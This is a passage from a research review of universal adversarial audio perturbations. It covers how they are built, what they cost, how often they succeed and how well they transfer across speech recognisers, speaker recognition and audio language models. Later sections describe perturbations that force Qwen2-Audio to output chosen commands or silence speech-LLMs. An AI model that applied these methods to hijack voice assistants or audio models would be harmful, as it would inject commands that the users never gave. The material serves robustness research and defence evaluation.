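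An attacker can also build a perturbation using only part of the model. *Breaking Audio Large Language Models by Attacking Only the Encoder* (2025) uses gradients from only the encoder, the network that converts sound into internal features for a language model. Its perturbation pushes those features towards a region that leads the language model to output the attacker's chosen text.

Defenders build universal perturbations the same way. *Continual Audio Deepfake Detection via Universal Adversarial Perturbation* (2025) takes gradient-sign steps to find a perturbation that makes a detector classify the features of genuine speech as fake. It stores the perturbation in a pool for the detector's next round of training.

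### Generator networks

A generator is a neural network that outputs perturbations. The attacker trains it once against the victim model. Each new perturbation then takes a single pass through the generator and needs no further gradients.

The best-known audio example is the fast audio perturbation generator (FAPG), which Xie, Li and colleagues (2020) introduced in *Enabling Fast and Universal Audio Adversarial Attack Using Generative Model*. Its basic form is not universal, because it takes a recording and outputs a perturbation for that recording. This took about 0.05 seconds in their tests, the same as FGSM. FAPG uses Wave-U-Net, a network that other researchers had designed to separate mixed sounds. It also learns a block of numbers for each target label and inserts that block halfway through the network, so one generator can aim at any label.

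During training, Xie and colleagues pick a random target label for each batch of 100 recordings, clip the generator's output to a bound, and minimise

loss on the target label + 0.1 · ‖perturbation‖.

They begin with a loose bound of 0.1 and tighten it to 0.05, and then to 0.03 for keyword and speaker recognition, because they found that training converges better this way. Training takes 10,000 steps.

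In the universal version, UAPG, the attacker keeps the trained generator fixed, replaces the recording at its input with a list of numbers, U, of the same length, and trains U instead. The generator turns U into a perturbation, the attacker adds it to a batch of recordings, and the gradient of the average loss passes back through both the victim and the generator to U. After 8,000 more steps, the same U produces a universal perturbation for each target label. The two stages use batches of 100, so together they take about 1.8 million gradients, 45 times as many as the preprint's 5,000 steps of PGD. This training gives the attacker a fast per-recording attack as well as universal perturbations for all the labels.

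Li, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Universal Adversarial Perturbations Generative Network for Speaker Recognition*, built a generator that produces universal perturbations directly. It turns 100 random numbers into a perturbation of 3,200 samples, or 200 milliseconds. New random numbers give a new perturbation, so the attacker can generate as many as needed, and a defence that recognises one fixed signal would not be enough.

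Training maximises R − λD. R is the highest-scoring wrong speaker's score minus the true speaker's score, capped at 10. D is the distortion, which Li and colleagues control through the L2 norm of the perturbation. A larger λ gives quieter but less reliable perturbations. Li and colleagues initialise the generator's last layer to zero, so the first perturbations are silent.

### Search without gradients

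The methods described so far all need gradients from the victim model or a substitute model. The attack in *Black-Box Universal Adversarial Attack on Automatic Speech Recognition Systems* (Reif, Bonasera and colleagues, 2025) needs only the victim's transcripts. The study, led by the German Aerospace Center, focused on maritime radio, where an attacker cannot know the messages in advance.

They use a genetic algorithm, which keeps a population of candidate perturbations and improves it by selection. The algorithm scores each candidate δ by its fitness, summed over the training recordings:

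character error rate − 10 · loudness penalty.

The penalty is zero while the average energy of δ stays below a chosen share of the recording's energy, for example 50%, and grows with any excess over that share. Individual samples have no hard bound, so there is no ε to compare with FGSM's. The algorithm does not need a gradient, so it can use the character error rate directly.

The search starts with 100 random candidates. In every generation, the best 20 survive unchanged, and the algorithm creates the rest by joining segments of two survivors and sometimes inserting short bursts of noise. The bursts are meant to resemble consonants such as p, t and k, which speech recognisers often get wrong. To keep the search small, the algorithm uses only 6,400 values for each four-second candidate and repeats each value for ten samples. About 95% of the values start at zero.

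With 100 candidates, 30 generations and ten recordings, the attack needs up to 30,000 transcriptions. This is only about seven times the average number of queries per recording in Chen and colleagues' black-box attack on speaker recognition, although the two attacks have different victims and goals. After the search, the attacker can reuse the perturbation without more queries.

The method depends on consistent feedback. OpenAI's Whisper recogniser can give different transcripts for the same recording, so a candidate that scored well in one generation may score badly in the next. Reif and colleagues found that fitness rose much more slowly on Whisper than on Wav2Vec 2.0, which always gives the same transcript for the same recording.

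### Length, timing and rooms

Attackers fit a universal perturbation to recordings of different lengths by padding or repeating it. Neekhara and colleagues compute a perturbation of 150,000 samples, about nine seconds at 16 kHz. They crop it for shorter recordings and pad it with silence for longer ones, which leaves the end of a longer recording unperturbed. Repetition covers a recording of any length. Li and colleagues repeat a 200-millisecond block, Xie and colleagues repeat a one-second block in their attack on speaker recognition, and Reif and colleagues repeat a four-second block. All three groups crop the last copy to fit.

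Repeating a short block gives the attacker fewer values to control, only 3,200 in Li and colleagues' block. Each value also appears many times in the recording, and its gradient is the sum of the gradients at all those positions. Gradients with different signs cancel, as those from different recordings can. Short blocks can still work well. Li and colleagues compared blocks of 200, 400 and 600 milliseconds and found little difference at moderate noise levels, but the shortest did best for very quiet perturbations. They suspect that longer blocks are harder to train, since all three had the same number of training passes.

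Repetition also means that the perturbation only has to tolerate delays shorter than one block. If the block lasts 200 milliseconds, then after the initial delay, starting 200 milliseconds late makes no difference, and starting 250 milliseconds late has the same effect as starting 50 milliseconds late.

Random cropping makes the perturbation work at different positions in a recording. At each training step, the attacker adds the perturbation to an excerpt that starts at a random point, so the same part of the perturbation may overlap a vowel in one step and a pause in the next. Averaging over these steps keeps only patterns that work in many positions. Li and colleagues and the 2026 preprint both use this method. Neekhara and colleagues instead always align the start of the perturbation with the start of the recording, so their results do not show whether it would work after a delay.

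The attacker can also explicitly minimise the average loss over many delays. For a delay τ, the model receives x[t] + v[t − τ]. *PhantomSound* (2023), a black-box attack on individual recordings, averages over four positions 100 milliseconds apart, which quadruples the number of queries. An attacker with access to gradients can draw one random delay at each step, so each step takes no more computation than before, although the training may need more steps.

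Fakih and colleagues make the perturbation tolerant to delay by repeating a short block of sound. They optimise the strength of each frequency and convert this spectrum into the block. Whatever spectrum the search finds, the result is a steady sound whose frequency content does not change over time. They describe it as only semi-invariant to delay, because a shift by part of a block preserves the strength of each frequency but changes how its waves line up with those of the speech.

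Liu and colleagues avoid the overlap by playing a segment of about one second before the speech, so there is no relative delay to model. The segment is universal because it works for most recordings, but it is not strictly a UAP because nothing is added to the recording itself. The attacker still has to make sure that the recogniser receives the segment first.

For echoes, attackers use a general technique called expectation over transformation. *An Integrated Algorithm for Robust and Imperceptible Audio Adversarial Examples* (2023), which attacks individual recordings, describes it as applying a random, realistic distortion to the adversarial recording at each training step before the model receives it. For sound, the distortion is usually a simulated room impulse response r, and the attacker lowers the average of

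loss((x + v) ∗ r)

over many recordings and rooms, where ∗ stands for the weighted sum that adds the echoes.

Xie and colleagues applied this to a UAP for speaker recognition. They simulated 120 random placements of the loudspeaker and microphone in a room of 5 by 5 by 3 metres, then trained the perturbation on 100 placements and tested it on the other 20. Perturbations trained without the simulation almost always failed in the simulated room. However, all the placements were in the same room, so the experiment does not show that the attack would work in a different one.

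Their formula also applies the same room response to the speech and the perturbation, as if both came from one loudspeaker. In the live attack they describe, a person speaks while a hidden loudspeaker plays the perturbation from somewhere else, so each sound would have its own echoes and delay. Abdoli and colleagues, who trained without simulated rooms, report that their perturbations do not perform well when played aloud.

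Masking is harder to exploit with a universal perturbation than with a per-recording one. Sun and colleagues calculate how loud a sound can be at each moment and frequency of a clean clip before people hear it, and they penalise any part of the perturbation above that threshold. A universal perturbation has to fit the thresholds of many clips instead of just one, and one clip may be silent where another has a loud vowel.

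The table lists the main constructions, with costs worked out from the published settings.

| Method | What it optimises | What the attacker needs | Length of the perturbation | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy with DDN (Abdoli and colleagues) | Shortest extra push for each recording not yet fooled | Gradients; 1,000 or 3,000 recordings | Same as the fixed-length input | Up to 50 gradients per recording in each pass |
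| Penalty method (Abdoli and colleagues) | Level plus weighted hinge loss | Gradients; 1,000 or 3,000 recordings, or just one | Same as the fixed-length input | 100 gradients per update |
| Greedy with transcription loss (Neekhara and colleagues) | Higher transcription loss until the character error rate passes 0.5 | Gradients; 5,000 recordings | 9 seconds, cropped or padded | Repeated sign steps per recording; total not stated |
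| Universal FGSM | Average loss, one step | Gradients; a set of recordings | 4 seconds in the 2026 preprint | One gradient per recording |
| Universal BIM or PGD | Average loss, many steps | Gradients; a set of recordings | 4 seconds in the 2026 preprint | 40,000 gradients |
| UAPG (Xie and colleagues) | Loss on the target label plus size, through a trained generator | Gradients; the victim's training set | Same as the fixed-length input | About 1.8 million gradients, for all target labels |
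| Generator from random numbers (Li and colleagues) | Margin of error minus weighted distortion | Gradients; 2,310 or 14,481 recordings | 200 milliseconds, repeated | Not stated; one pass per new perturbation after training |
| Genetic algorithm (Reif and colleagues) | Character error rate minus loudness penalty | Transcripts only; 10 recordings | 4 seconds, repeated | Up to 30,000 transcriptions |

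## How often do universal perturbations fool audio systems?

A universal perturbation usually causes errors on more than half of new recordings, and often on more than 80%, when used against the model the attacker computed it for. Published rates for other models range from 0% to 100%, partly because the perturbations differ in loudness. The 2026 perturbation that transfers best to other models has about five times the power of the speech it is added to.

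### Sound and keyword classifiers

Abdoli and colleagues attacked five networks that classify raw waveforms from UrbanSound8K. They computed each perturbation on 1,000 training clips and tested it on 874 others. An untargeted attack succeeds if it changes the label to any other label. The table gives success rates on the test clips, with the average SNR in brackets. The targeted rates are averages over the ten possible target labels.

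| Network | Greedy, untargeted | Penalty, untargeted | Greedy, targeted | Penalty, targeted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1D CNN Rand | 41.2% (25.2 dB) | 87.6% (20.4 dB) | 67.2% (25.3 dB) | 85.4% (23.5 dB) |
| 1D CNN Gamma | 73.7% (22.9 dB) | 85.8% (20.6 dB) | 79.5% (23.6 dB) | 88.8% (22.8 dB) |
| ENVnet-V2 | 66.9% (25.0 dB) | 83.1% (18.7 dB) | 76.7% (22.7 dB) | 87.7% (21.8 dB) |
| SincNet | 88.6% (24.0 dB) | 91.9% (30.0 dB) | 89.9% (28.7 dB) | 97.1% (30.4 dB) |
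| SincNet+VGG19 | 83.8% (26.4 dB) | 86.5% (23.6 dB) | 87.2% (26.2 dB) | 89.8% (26.7 dB) |

The penalty method beat the greedy method in every comparison, but in the untargeted attacks its noise was also 2 to 6 dB louder on four of the five networks, which may explain some of its advantage there. Loudness cannot be the whole explanation, because on SincNet the penalty method was more successful with noise that was 6 dB quieter.

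Targeted success was higher than untargeted success in nine of the ten pairs, the opposite of the pattern with FGSM. Part of the difference arises because a clip that already has the target label counts as a targeted success if its label stays the same. Averaged over ten targets, such clips make up a tenth of the collection. The rest of the difference is less surprising for a universal perturbation than for a per-recording one. Untargeted UAPs for images also tend to push most inputs towards a few dominant labels, so aiming at one label from the start makes the attack little harder.

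The noise may have been louder than these SNRs suggest. Abdoli and colleagues kept samples between 0 and 1, where silence is about 0.5, and their formula divides the root-mean-square value of the recording by that of the perturbation. They do not mention subtracting the 0.5 first. If they did not, the formula included that constant in the recording's level, which would add about 14 dB to the SNR of a clip whose sound has a root-mean-square level of 0.1 around the midpoint.

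Their peak measurements suggest they did not subtract it. For four of the five networks, the greedy targeted attack has a relative peak loudness of exactly −18.416 dB. That is the bound of 0.12 in decibels, so the highest value in every clip must have been 1.

Abdoli and colleagues also attacked the spoken-command network that won a 2017 TensorFlow competition. They computed the perturbation on 3,000 one-second clips and tested it on 158,537. The greedy method succeeded in 83.4% of untargeted attacks and 85.5% of targeted ones, and the penalty method succeeded in 87.5% and 85.0%, all at reported SNRs between 26.7 and 28.5 dB. When they submitted the network's answers to the competition's scoring system, it put the accuracy at about 19%. Guessing evenly among the network's 32 outputs would be right about 3% of the time, although Abdoli and colleagues describe the 19% as close to random guessing.

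### Speaker recognition

Xie and colleagues tried to make every voice pass as one chosen speaker. They attacked an x-vector system, which compares voices by their embeddings. It had 109 enrolled speakers and correctly identified the speaker in 92.8% of 8,896 clean test recordings. The researchers computed one perturbation for each of the 109 speakers and added it to recordings of the other 108.

| Bound ε | Relative peak loudness | Average success | Least and most successful target | Average success in a simulated room |
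|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | −33.96 dB | 83.82% | 53.32% and 95.48% | 78.25% |
| 0.03 | −23.27 dB | 98.40% | 95.31% and 99.91% | 86.17% |
| 0.05 | −18.84 dB | 99.95% | 98.47% and 100% | 90.19% |

The choice of target matters most when the noise is quiet. At ε = 0.01 some speakers were nearly twice as easy to imitate as others, while at ε = 0.05 almost every attempt succeeded. The last column shows results for perturbations that Xie and colleagues trained with simulated echoes. For perturbations trained without them, the average success rate at ε = 0.05 fell from 99.95% to 1.33% once they simulated the room. They did not play any of the perturbations through a real loudspeaker.

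Li and colleagues attacked SincNet models trained to recognise 462 speakers from TIMIT, a collection of short sentences read aloud, and 2,484 speakers from LibriSpeech. Before the attack, the models misidentified 1.52% of TIMIT recordings and 0.30% of LibriSpeech recordings. Untargeted perturbations from their generator raised these error rates to 92.4–97.5% on TIMIT and 93.7–99.7% on LibriSpeech, depending on how heavily training penalised noise.

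Targeted attacks succeeded less often on the larger collection, LibriSpeech, than on TIMIT. The average success rate over five target speakers was 97.2% on TIMIT and 64.1% on LibriSpeech, where individual targets ranged from 40.8% to 95.5%. Li and colleagues attribute the difference to the number of speakers, but the two collections also differ in their recordings. The LibriSpeech average is only rough, since it uses five of the 2,484 speakers as targets.

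The noise levels in that study are hard to interpret. It reports SNRs of 44 to 50 dB for the untargeted attacks on TIMIT and 29 to 34 dB on LibriSpeech. But the printed formula takes ten times the logarithm of a ratio of L2 norms, whereas the standard definition squares the norms. If Li and colleagues had used the formula as printed, 50 dB would correspond to a standard SNR of 100 dB. Noise at that level would be quieter than the rounding error of a 16-bit file, so the formula is probably a misprint. Even a standard SNR of 50 dB fits poorly with the PESQ score of 3.00 for the same recordings, which indicates a clearly degraded signal.

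In both studies the test recordings were new but the voices were not, since an identification system can only name people it has enrolled.

### Speech recognition before 2025

Neekhara and colleagues counted an attack on the DeepSpeech recogniser as successful if the character error rate exceeded 0.5. They also tested the same perturbations, without further training, on a recogniser based on WaveNet, a different kind of network.

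| Bound (16-bit values) | Relative peak loudness | Success on DeepSpeech | Average character error rate on DeepSpeech | Success on WaveNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | −41.86 dB | 56.13% | 0.64 | not reported |
| 150 | −38.34 dB | 72.49% | 0.82 | 26.97% |
| 200 | −35.84 dB | 80.47% | 0.95 | 31.18% |
| 300 | −32.32 dB | 89.06% | 1.11 | 42.05% |
| 400 | −29.82 dB | 88.24% | 1.07 | 63.28% |

(Their text gives a success rate of 65% at a bound of 100, where their table has 56.13%.)

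Abdoli and colleagues cite 88.24% as the attack's best result, though it was slightly more successful at the lower bound of 300. *WaveGuard* reproduced the attack to test its defences, and it succeeded on 81% of recordings. This drop is modest, and much smaller than in later reruns of the greedy image attack.

Making a recogniser output one chosen sentence for any recording is much harder. *CommanderUAP* (Sun, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) reports tests of ten commands on Kaldi, a widely used open-source recogniser. The perturbations succeeded 64.6% of the time on average and 84.0% for the easiest command. The average was 50.4% when the recordings were played aloud. The paper also summarises a 2021 attack on DeepSpeech by Zong and colleagues, which produced five chosen commands about 99% of the time when the perturbation could be as loud as necessary. After further training to reduce the perturbation's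 peaks, the average fell to 54.21%.

### Commercial recognisers in 2025 and 2026

Recent studies mostly attack commercial services, which return only a transcript, so the attacker computes the perturbation on an open model and relies on it also working on the service. In *Whispering Under the Eaves* (Jin, Cao and colleagues, 2025), the attacker is a caller who wants to stop an eavesdropper from automatically transcribing private calls. The paper's system, AudioShield, uses an autoencoder, a network that compresses and rebuilds sound, and adds a fixed perturbation to the compressed speech. The perturbation is universal only in this compressed form, because the resulting change to the waveform differs between recordings.

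They computed it on DeepSpeech2 with 500 audiobook clips from LibriSpeech and tested it on 2,000 clips from VCTK, which has different speakers. Sun and colleagues computed DUAP with a Whisper model as the speech recogniser. DUAP also makes the speaker sound like a chosen person to a speaker recognition system. They tested its effect on transcription with 150 LibriSpeech clips. Both studies required a character error rate of at least 0.5. The last column shows the results Jin and colleagues got when they reran the method of Neekhara and colleagues, also on DeepSpeech2.

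| Recogniser | AudioShield | DUAP | Neekhara and colleagues' method, rerun |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 90.55% | not tested | 31.10% |
| Amazon | 77.75% | not tested | 32.27% |
| iFlytek | 80.10% | 60.0% | 74.60% |
| Alibaba | 81.05% | 84.2% | 58.17% |
| Tencent | not tested | 84.0% | not tested |
| Whisper | 85.43% (large-v3) | 100% (small, used to compute it) | 24.42% (large-v3) |
| Qwen-Audio | 77.22% | not tested | 45.08% |
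| MooER | 79.99% | not tested | 39.49% |

Qwen-Audio and MooER combine a speech encoder with a large language model, and AudioShield worked about as well on them as on the commercial services.

AudioShield's figures in the table are for a perturbation that steers transcripts towards "open the door", one of its better targets. On iFlytek, AudioShield averaged 70.60% over ten such target sentences. AdvDDoS, an earlier universal attack, averaged 60.75% there and did better than AudioShield on two of the ten. Jin and colleagues removed recordings for which a recogniser returned nothing or repeated a short string many times. They treat these outputs as detected anomalies, but an eavesdropper would not learn the words from them either, so the exclusion may understate how well AudioShield serves its purpose.

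The researchers also played ten recordings to each of three voice assistants, from distances of 10, 20 and 50 cm. They tried each combination three times and counted the best result. AudioShield succeeded in 62 of 90 cases. It fooled Amazon Alexa least often, in 12 of 30 cases, compared with 28 of 30 for Apple Siri.

Sun and colleagues tested DUAP on speaker recognition. They enrolled 81 VCTK speakers, with one as the target, and tried to make 800 recordings of the other 80 pass as that speaker. The attack succeeded every time on the three models used to compute it and on two unseen models. On a third unseen model, an older i-vector system, it succeeded 99.9% of the time.

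However, the SNR was −6.96 dB, so the perturbation had about five times the power of the speech, or a little over twice its amplitude. Sun and colleagues claim that DUAP is harder to hear than earlier attacks, and it was quieter than the two earlier attacks on speech recognisers in their comparison. The part of its training meant to hide the noise under the speech contributed very little, since removing it changed the SNR by less than 0.1 dB. Sun and colleagues did not test random noise at the same level, so it is unclear how many of the wrong transcripts came from the perturbation's design and how many from drowning out the words. The speaker results do not have this problem, because random noise would not make 80 different people sound like the same chosen speaker.

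### Language models that take audio input

*Breaking Audio Large Language Models by Attacking Only the Encoder* (2025) tests whether one perturbation can replace whatever a person says with the attacker's words. The model attacked was Qwen2-Audio, and the three target sentences were "Hey Qwen", "Unlock the door" and "I will delete your data". An attack counted as a success only if the transcript matched the target exactly, apart from capitals, punctuation and spacing.

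The attackers computed each perturbation on LibriSpeech and tested it on speakers and recordings they had not used to compute it. They tested 1,000 recordings from each of three collections: difficult LibriSpeech readings, one-second keywords, and telephone-style speech in American, British and Australian accents. The average success rate across the three collections ranged from 72.8% to 92.6%, depending on the target.

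These results are good evidence that the perturbation transfers to new speakers and recording conditions, but not to new models, because all the experiments used Qwen2-Audio. Developers often reuse the encoder that the attack relies on, so the same perturbation might work on another language model with that encoder, though each model learns to interpret the encoder's output in its own way. The paper describes the noise as imperceptible, but a perturbation at the full bound of 0.02 would give speech with a level of 0.05 an SNR of only 8 dB.

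Ma, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Acoustic Adversarial Attacks for Flexible Control of Speech-LLMs*, played a fixed audio segment before the speech to make a language model output nothing. Like the prefix described earlier, the segment is universal but not strictly a UAP. They computed it on one part of LibriSpeech and tested it on another, using both greedy search, which always picks the most likely next piece of text, and beam search, which keeps several candidate outputs (here five) and picks the best at the end.

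| Length of segment | Qwen2-Audio, greedy search | Qwen2-Audio, beam search | Granite-Speech, greedy search | Granite-Speech, beam search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.64 s | 0% | 0% | 0.1% | 0% |
| 1.6 s | 95.5% | 95.8% | 74.0% | 17.3% |
| 3.2 s | 100% | 99.9% | 98.5% | 46.0% |
| 6.4 s | 100% | 100% | 100% | 81.1% |

In earlier work, 0.64 seconds of sound was enough to silence a medium-sized Whisper model. Ma and colleagues suggest that the new models need longer segments because they are about nine times larger. But size does not explain the gap between Qwen2-Audio and Granite-Speech, which are about equally large. Users can change one Granite-Speech setting without retraining the model, and doing so cut the success rate of the 3.2-second segment by more than half.

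### What did listeners hear?

Few of these studies tested the audio on human listeners. Abdoli and colleagues did, and they report that listeners could hear the noise but still recognised the original sound. In the survey by Sun, Zhao and colleagues, 98.8% of responses showed no awareness of the hidden command. That figure would include listeners who heard an obvious hiss but no words, because it measures awareness of the command rather than the noise.

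In the most detailed test, Jin and colleagues collected 49 valid responses from people who rated clip quality from 1 (very poor) to 5 (very good) without knowing which clips had been altered. AudioShield scored 2.91 on average. The waveform perturbations scored much lower: 1.56 for the method of Neekhara and colleagues, 1.44 for AdvDDoS and 1.16 for the method of Zong and colleagues. In a separate test over a Zoom call, 36 listeners gave AudioShield 3.61. These ratings measure quality, but a listener might understand every word of a clip that sounds unpleasant.

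Jin and colleagues also scored all 2,000 test clips with NISQA, a neural network that predicts such ratings. Its scores, 2.45, 1.71, 1.54 and 1.33, rank the four methods in the same order as the listeners did, though the listeners heard only five clips per method. Sun and colleagues report only a NISQA score for DUAP, 1.63, which falls between the scores of two methods that listeners rated at about 1.5. If NISQA scores relate to listener ratings in the same way for DUAP, people would find its recordings close to very poor.

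Simpler measures, such as SNR, may be less reliable. Vadillo and Santana (2022) studied how people perceive universal audio perturbations. *Breaking Audio Large Language Models by Attacking Only the Encoder* summarises their work as showing that such measures agree poorly with human judgement and that researchers need stricter listening tests. This weakens claims based on decibels alone, including Xie and colleagues' claim that their noise is "quasi-imperceptible". Li and colleagues likewise based their description of their best TIMIT result as "noticeable but not intrusive" on a PESQ score, not on listeners' judgements.

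### What governs the success rate?

An attacker needs few recordings to compute a universal perturbation. Neekhara and colleagues found that 1,000 were enough for a success rate of about 80% on DeepSpeech. With 5,000, the perturbations worked nearly as well on new recordings as on those used to compute them, with a gap of at most 2.8 percentage points.

For sound classifiers, the method matters more than the number of clips. Against 1D CNN Rand, both of Abdoli and colleagues' methods succeeded on at least 90% of the training clips. On test clips, the success rate fell to 41.2% for the greedy method and 87.6% for the penalty method. Across the five networks, the gap between training and test clips ranged from 3 to 50 percentage points for the untargeted greedy method and was at most 7 points for the penalty method. The smaller gap is consistent with the wider margins that the penalty method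 is designed to produce.

Untargeted perturbations computed from a single clip changed the labels of 69.8% of test clips on average against 1D CNN Gamma, compared with 85.8% for a perturbation computed from 1,000 clips. The single-clip rate ranged from 56.1% for a clip of an idling engine to 79.6% for a jackhammer. These perturbations were also about 2 dB louder than the one from 1,000 clips, which partly made up for the missing data. Targeted perturbations from a single clip succeeded 60.2% of the time.

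On DeepSpeech, raising the noise bound from 100 to 300 added 33 percentage points to the success rate, but raising it further to 400 added nothing. On WaveNet, the increase from 300 to 400 added 21 points, so an attacker who relies on transfer has a reason to use more noise than the original model requires.

Tests of the attack by Zong and colleagues show how much the loudness of the perturbation can change a published success rate. Jin and colleagues found that the attack garbled 51.10% of transcripts from Alibaba's service. Sun and colleagues found that it garbled all transcripts from the same service, but at an SNR of −21.83 dB, where the perturbation has about 150 times the power of the speech. The test recordings also differed, but at that level almost any noise would hide the words.

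Some models resist universal perturbations much better than others, even when the attacker can use their gradients. Sun, Zhao and colleagues report that Lu and colleagues (2021) attacked three types of speech recogniser without limiting the perturbation's size, aiming to produce either "thank you" or an empty transcript. The success rate was above 99% on a recogniser that generates text while attending to the whole recording, but close to 0% on one that labels each frame separately. However, Zong and colleagues made DeepSpeech, which is also of the frame-by-frame type, transcribe chosen commands, so the type of recogniser alone does not determine whether an attack succeeds.

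Transfer is the least predictable factor. Abdoli and colleagues tested it between every pair of their five sound classifiers. The table shows the results for the untargeted penalty method, with the network used to compute the perturbation on the left.

| Computed on | 1D CNN Rand | 1D CNN Gamma | ENVnet-V2 | SincNet | SincNet+VGG19 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1D CNN Rand | – | 55.8% | 34.2% | 67.5% | 38.8% |
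| 1D CNN Gamma | 42.3% | – | 29.5% | 69.8% | 67.2% |
| ENVnet-V2 | 39.0% | 50.3% | – | 49.0% | 47.9% |
| SincNet | 14.2% | 17.0% | 10.3% | – | 18.5% |
| SincNet+VGG19 | 25.3% | 19.2% | 19.4% | 34.0% | – |

On average, the perturbations fooled other networks 37% of the time, compared with 87% for the networks they were computed for. SincNet was the easiest network to fool directly, but its perturbation transferred worst, probably because it was too quiet to fool the other four networks. It was about 6 to 11 dB quieter than the perturbations computed for them.

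The untargeted greedy perturbations transferred less well, at 27% on average. Targeted penalty perturbations produced the chosen label on 13% of clips. If that figure covers all ten targets equally, they barely transferred, because a network unaffected by the perturbation would produce the chosen label on 10% of clips. The targeted greedy perturbations transferred better, at 27%, although they were less successful on their own networks. The penalty method may fit targeted perturbations more closely to the details of one network.

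In speaker recognition, universal perturbations can also fail on models other than the one used to compute them. When Sun and colleagues reran the method of Xie and colleagues, it made voices pass as the target 73.4% of the time on the ECAPA model they used to compute the perturbation, but only 1.3% of the time on an x-vector model and never on a HuBERT model. DUAP succeeded every time on both of those models. Sun and colleagues credit their use of three different models in training, but DUAP's noise was also 19 dB louder. Loudness alone cannot make one person sound like another, since the much louder perturbation of Zong and colleagues never did so on any of the six models. It could still help a perturbation that already makes voices sound more like the target, and rerunning DUAP and the method of Xie and colleagues at the same SNR would show by how much.

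## Why are these two attacks the usual comparison?

Researchers use FGSM as a baseline to show how much damage an attacker can do with very little effort, and universal perturbations to show what is possible without knowing the recording in advance. They rarely run both in one study, and several recent studies leave out FGSM. Some researchers explain what each baseline is for, while others note only that an attack is common.

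### One setting and ready-made code

FGSM has few settings. In their 2018 report on CleverHans, a software library of attacks, Papernot and colleagues list one main parameter for it, the bound ε, and an option to clip the result to the valid range. BIM also needs a step size and a number of steps. The Carlini-Wagner attack has at least five settings, including a required margin of misclassification, a learning rate and a starting value for the constant that balances the size of the perturbation against the success of the attack.

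Extra settings make a baseline harder to reproduce. *Study of Pre-processing Defenses against Adversarial Attacks* (Joshi, Villalba and colleagues, 2021) tests a speaker identification system against FGSM, BIM, PGD, the Carlini-Wagner attack and universal perturbations. For the Carlini-Wagner attack, the paper gives the maximum number of adjustments to the trade-off constant as five in one passage and ten in another. An FGSM result at a stated ε is less ambiguous, though the researcher still has to choose a loss and decide whether to perturb the waveform or the features.

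Papernot and colleagues argue for sharing code because a model's high accuracy under an attack that its developers programmed themselves could mean either that the model is robust or that the program is a weak version of the attack. They ask researchers to report the library's version number along with the attacks and settings, and they raise the major version number whenever a bug fix changes a benchmark result. Versions of an attack can easily diverge. For example, the FGSM formula printed in their own report omits the sign function, so anyone who implemented it would get a different attack.

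Papernot and colleagues' example of how to report a result also uses FGSM, giving an accuracy of 97.9% on a test set attacked at ε = 0.3. None of the library's eleven attacks is universal, so CleverHans made FGSM a convenient baseline but not UAPs. They also claim that a high accuracy obtained with the library assures researchers that a model is robust. This claim is too strong, because a model can have high accuracy against a correctly implemented but weak attack without being robust.

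The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, a Python library originally developed by IBM, has a similar purpose. *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v1.0.0* (2018) lists researchers who benchmark new attacks or defences among the library's intended users. *Attacks and Faults Injection in Self-Driving Agents on the Carla Simulator* (2022) notes that running one of the library's attacks requires only the classifier and a few parameters, such as the loss and the input size.

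Joshi and colleagues used the toolbox through Armory, a toolkit that supplies complete test set-ups. Armory also included universal perturbations that other people had already computed on a SincNet model. Joshi and colleagues added these to the recordings for their own x-vector system, which required no gradient computation. They chose this test because universal perturbations for images had transferred between networks, so one perturbation might threaten any classifier. The x-vector system resisted the SincNet perturbations, but a UAP computed on the x-vector system itself could have done better.

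Toolkits only partly explain why researchers usually compare against these two attacks. For *Representation Learning to Classify and Detect Adversarial Attacks* (2021), Villalba, Joshi and colleagues took their attacks on speech recognition from Armory and the toolbox, but wrote their own code for the FGSM, BIM, PGD and Carlini-Wagner attacks on speaker recognition.

### The cost in gradients

Each gradient takes one forward and one backward pass through the model, so gradient counts show how much computation different attacks need. Unlike measured run times, they don't depend on hardware or batching.

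FGSM needs one gradient per recording, and ten-step PGD needs ten. Computing a greedy UAP from 1,000 recordings, with up to 50 inner steps for each, takes up to 50,000 gradients for one pass. The attacker can then add the perturbation to any number of recordings without computing more gradients.

| Attack | 1,000 recordings | 5,000 recordings | 50,000 recordings |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 1,000 gradients | 5,000 | 50,000 |
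| PGD, ten steps | 10,000 | 50,000 | 500,000 |
| Greedy UAP, one pass | up to 50,000 | up to 50,000 | up to 50,000 |

The UAP and another attack require the same number of gradients when the number of recordings equals the UAP's total gradients divided by the other attack's gradients per recording. That number is 5,000 for ten-step PGD and 50,000 for FGSM. Five greedy passes would multiply both numbers by up to five. The algorithm skips recordings on which the current perturbation already fools the model, so a pass may need far fewer gradients than the maximum.

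The number of recordings needed before a UAP saves computation depends heavily on which per-recording attack it replaces. The strongest PGD attack used by Joshi and colleagues took 100 steps from each of ten random starting points, or 1,000 gradients per recording. A UAP that required 50,000 gradients would match that attack's total at 50 recordings. The longest Carlini-Wagner runs in *AS2T*, at 9,000 iterations each, would require more computation than the UAP by the sixth recording.

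The amount of computing that attacks require also limits what researchers can test. Joshi and colleagues gave this as their reason for using only 1,283 test recordings. On that set, FGSM needs 1,283 gradients for one bound, while their strongest PGD attack needs almost 1.3 million. Villalba and colleagues attacked only 100 recordings in their speech recognition test for the same reason.

For a researcher with about 1,000 test recordings, FGSM takes far less computation than creating a new UAP. A UAP saves computation only if the attacker reuses it many times. Sun and colleagues make a version of this argument in *DUAP*, saying that the computation needed to attack each input separately limits real-time use.

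For live speech, however, the timing of the computation matters more than the amount. An attacker can compute a UAP before the speaker begins, but needs the recording to compute FGSM's single gradient. By the time the speaker has finished a sentence, the recogniser may already have transcribed it, and a faster computer would not remove the wait for the recording.

### Attacking speech that nobody has spoken yet

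This makes a UAP the natural reference for any attack that must work without the full recording. The clearest recent example is *Hearing the Unspoken* (Xie, Cullen and colleagues, June 2026), which tests an attack on live speech. The attacker listens to the first one to four seconds and then adds noise to a later three-second window. A language model, Llama 3 8B, predicts the next words from a transcript of the opening. A generator network combines the opening sound with the text and outputs a perturbation. Xie and colleagues call this the Semantic Gambit.

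Xie and colleagues attacked Wav2Vec 2.0 Large, using test recordings from LibriSpeech. They measured the word error rate, which works like the character error rate but counts words and compares the transcript with what the speaker said. Every perturbation had an SNR of 20 dB within the window. They tested four opening lengths, each with a delay of 0, 0.5 or 1 second before the noise began.

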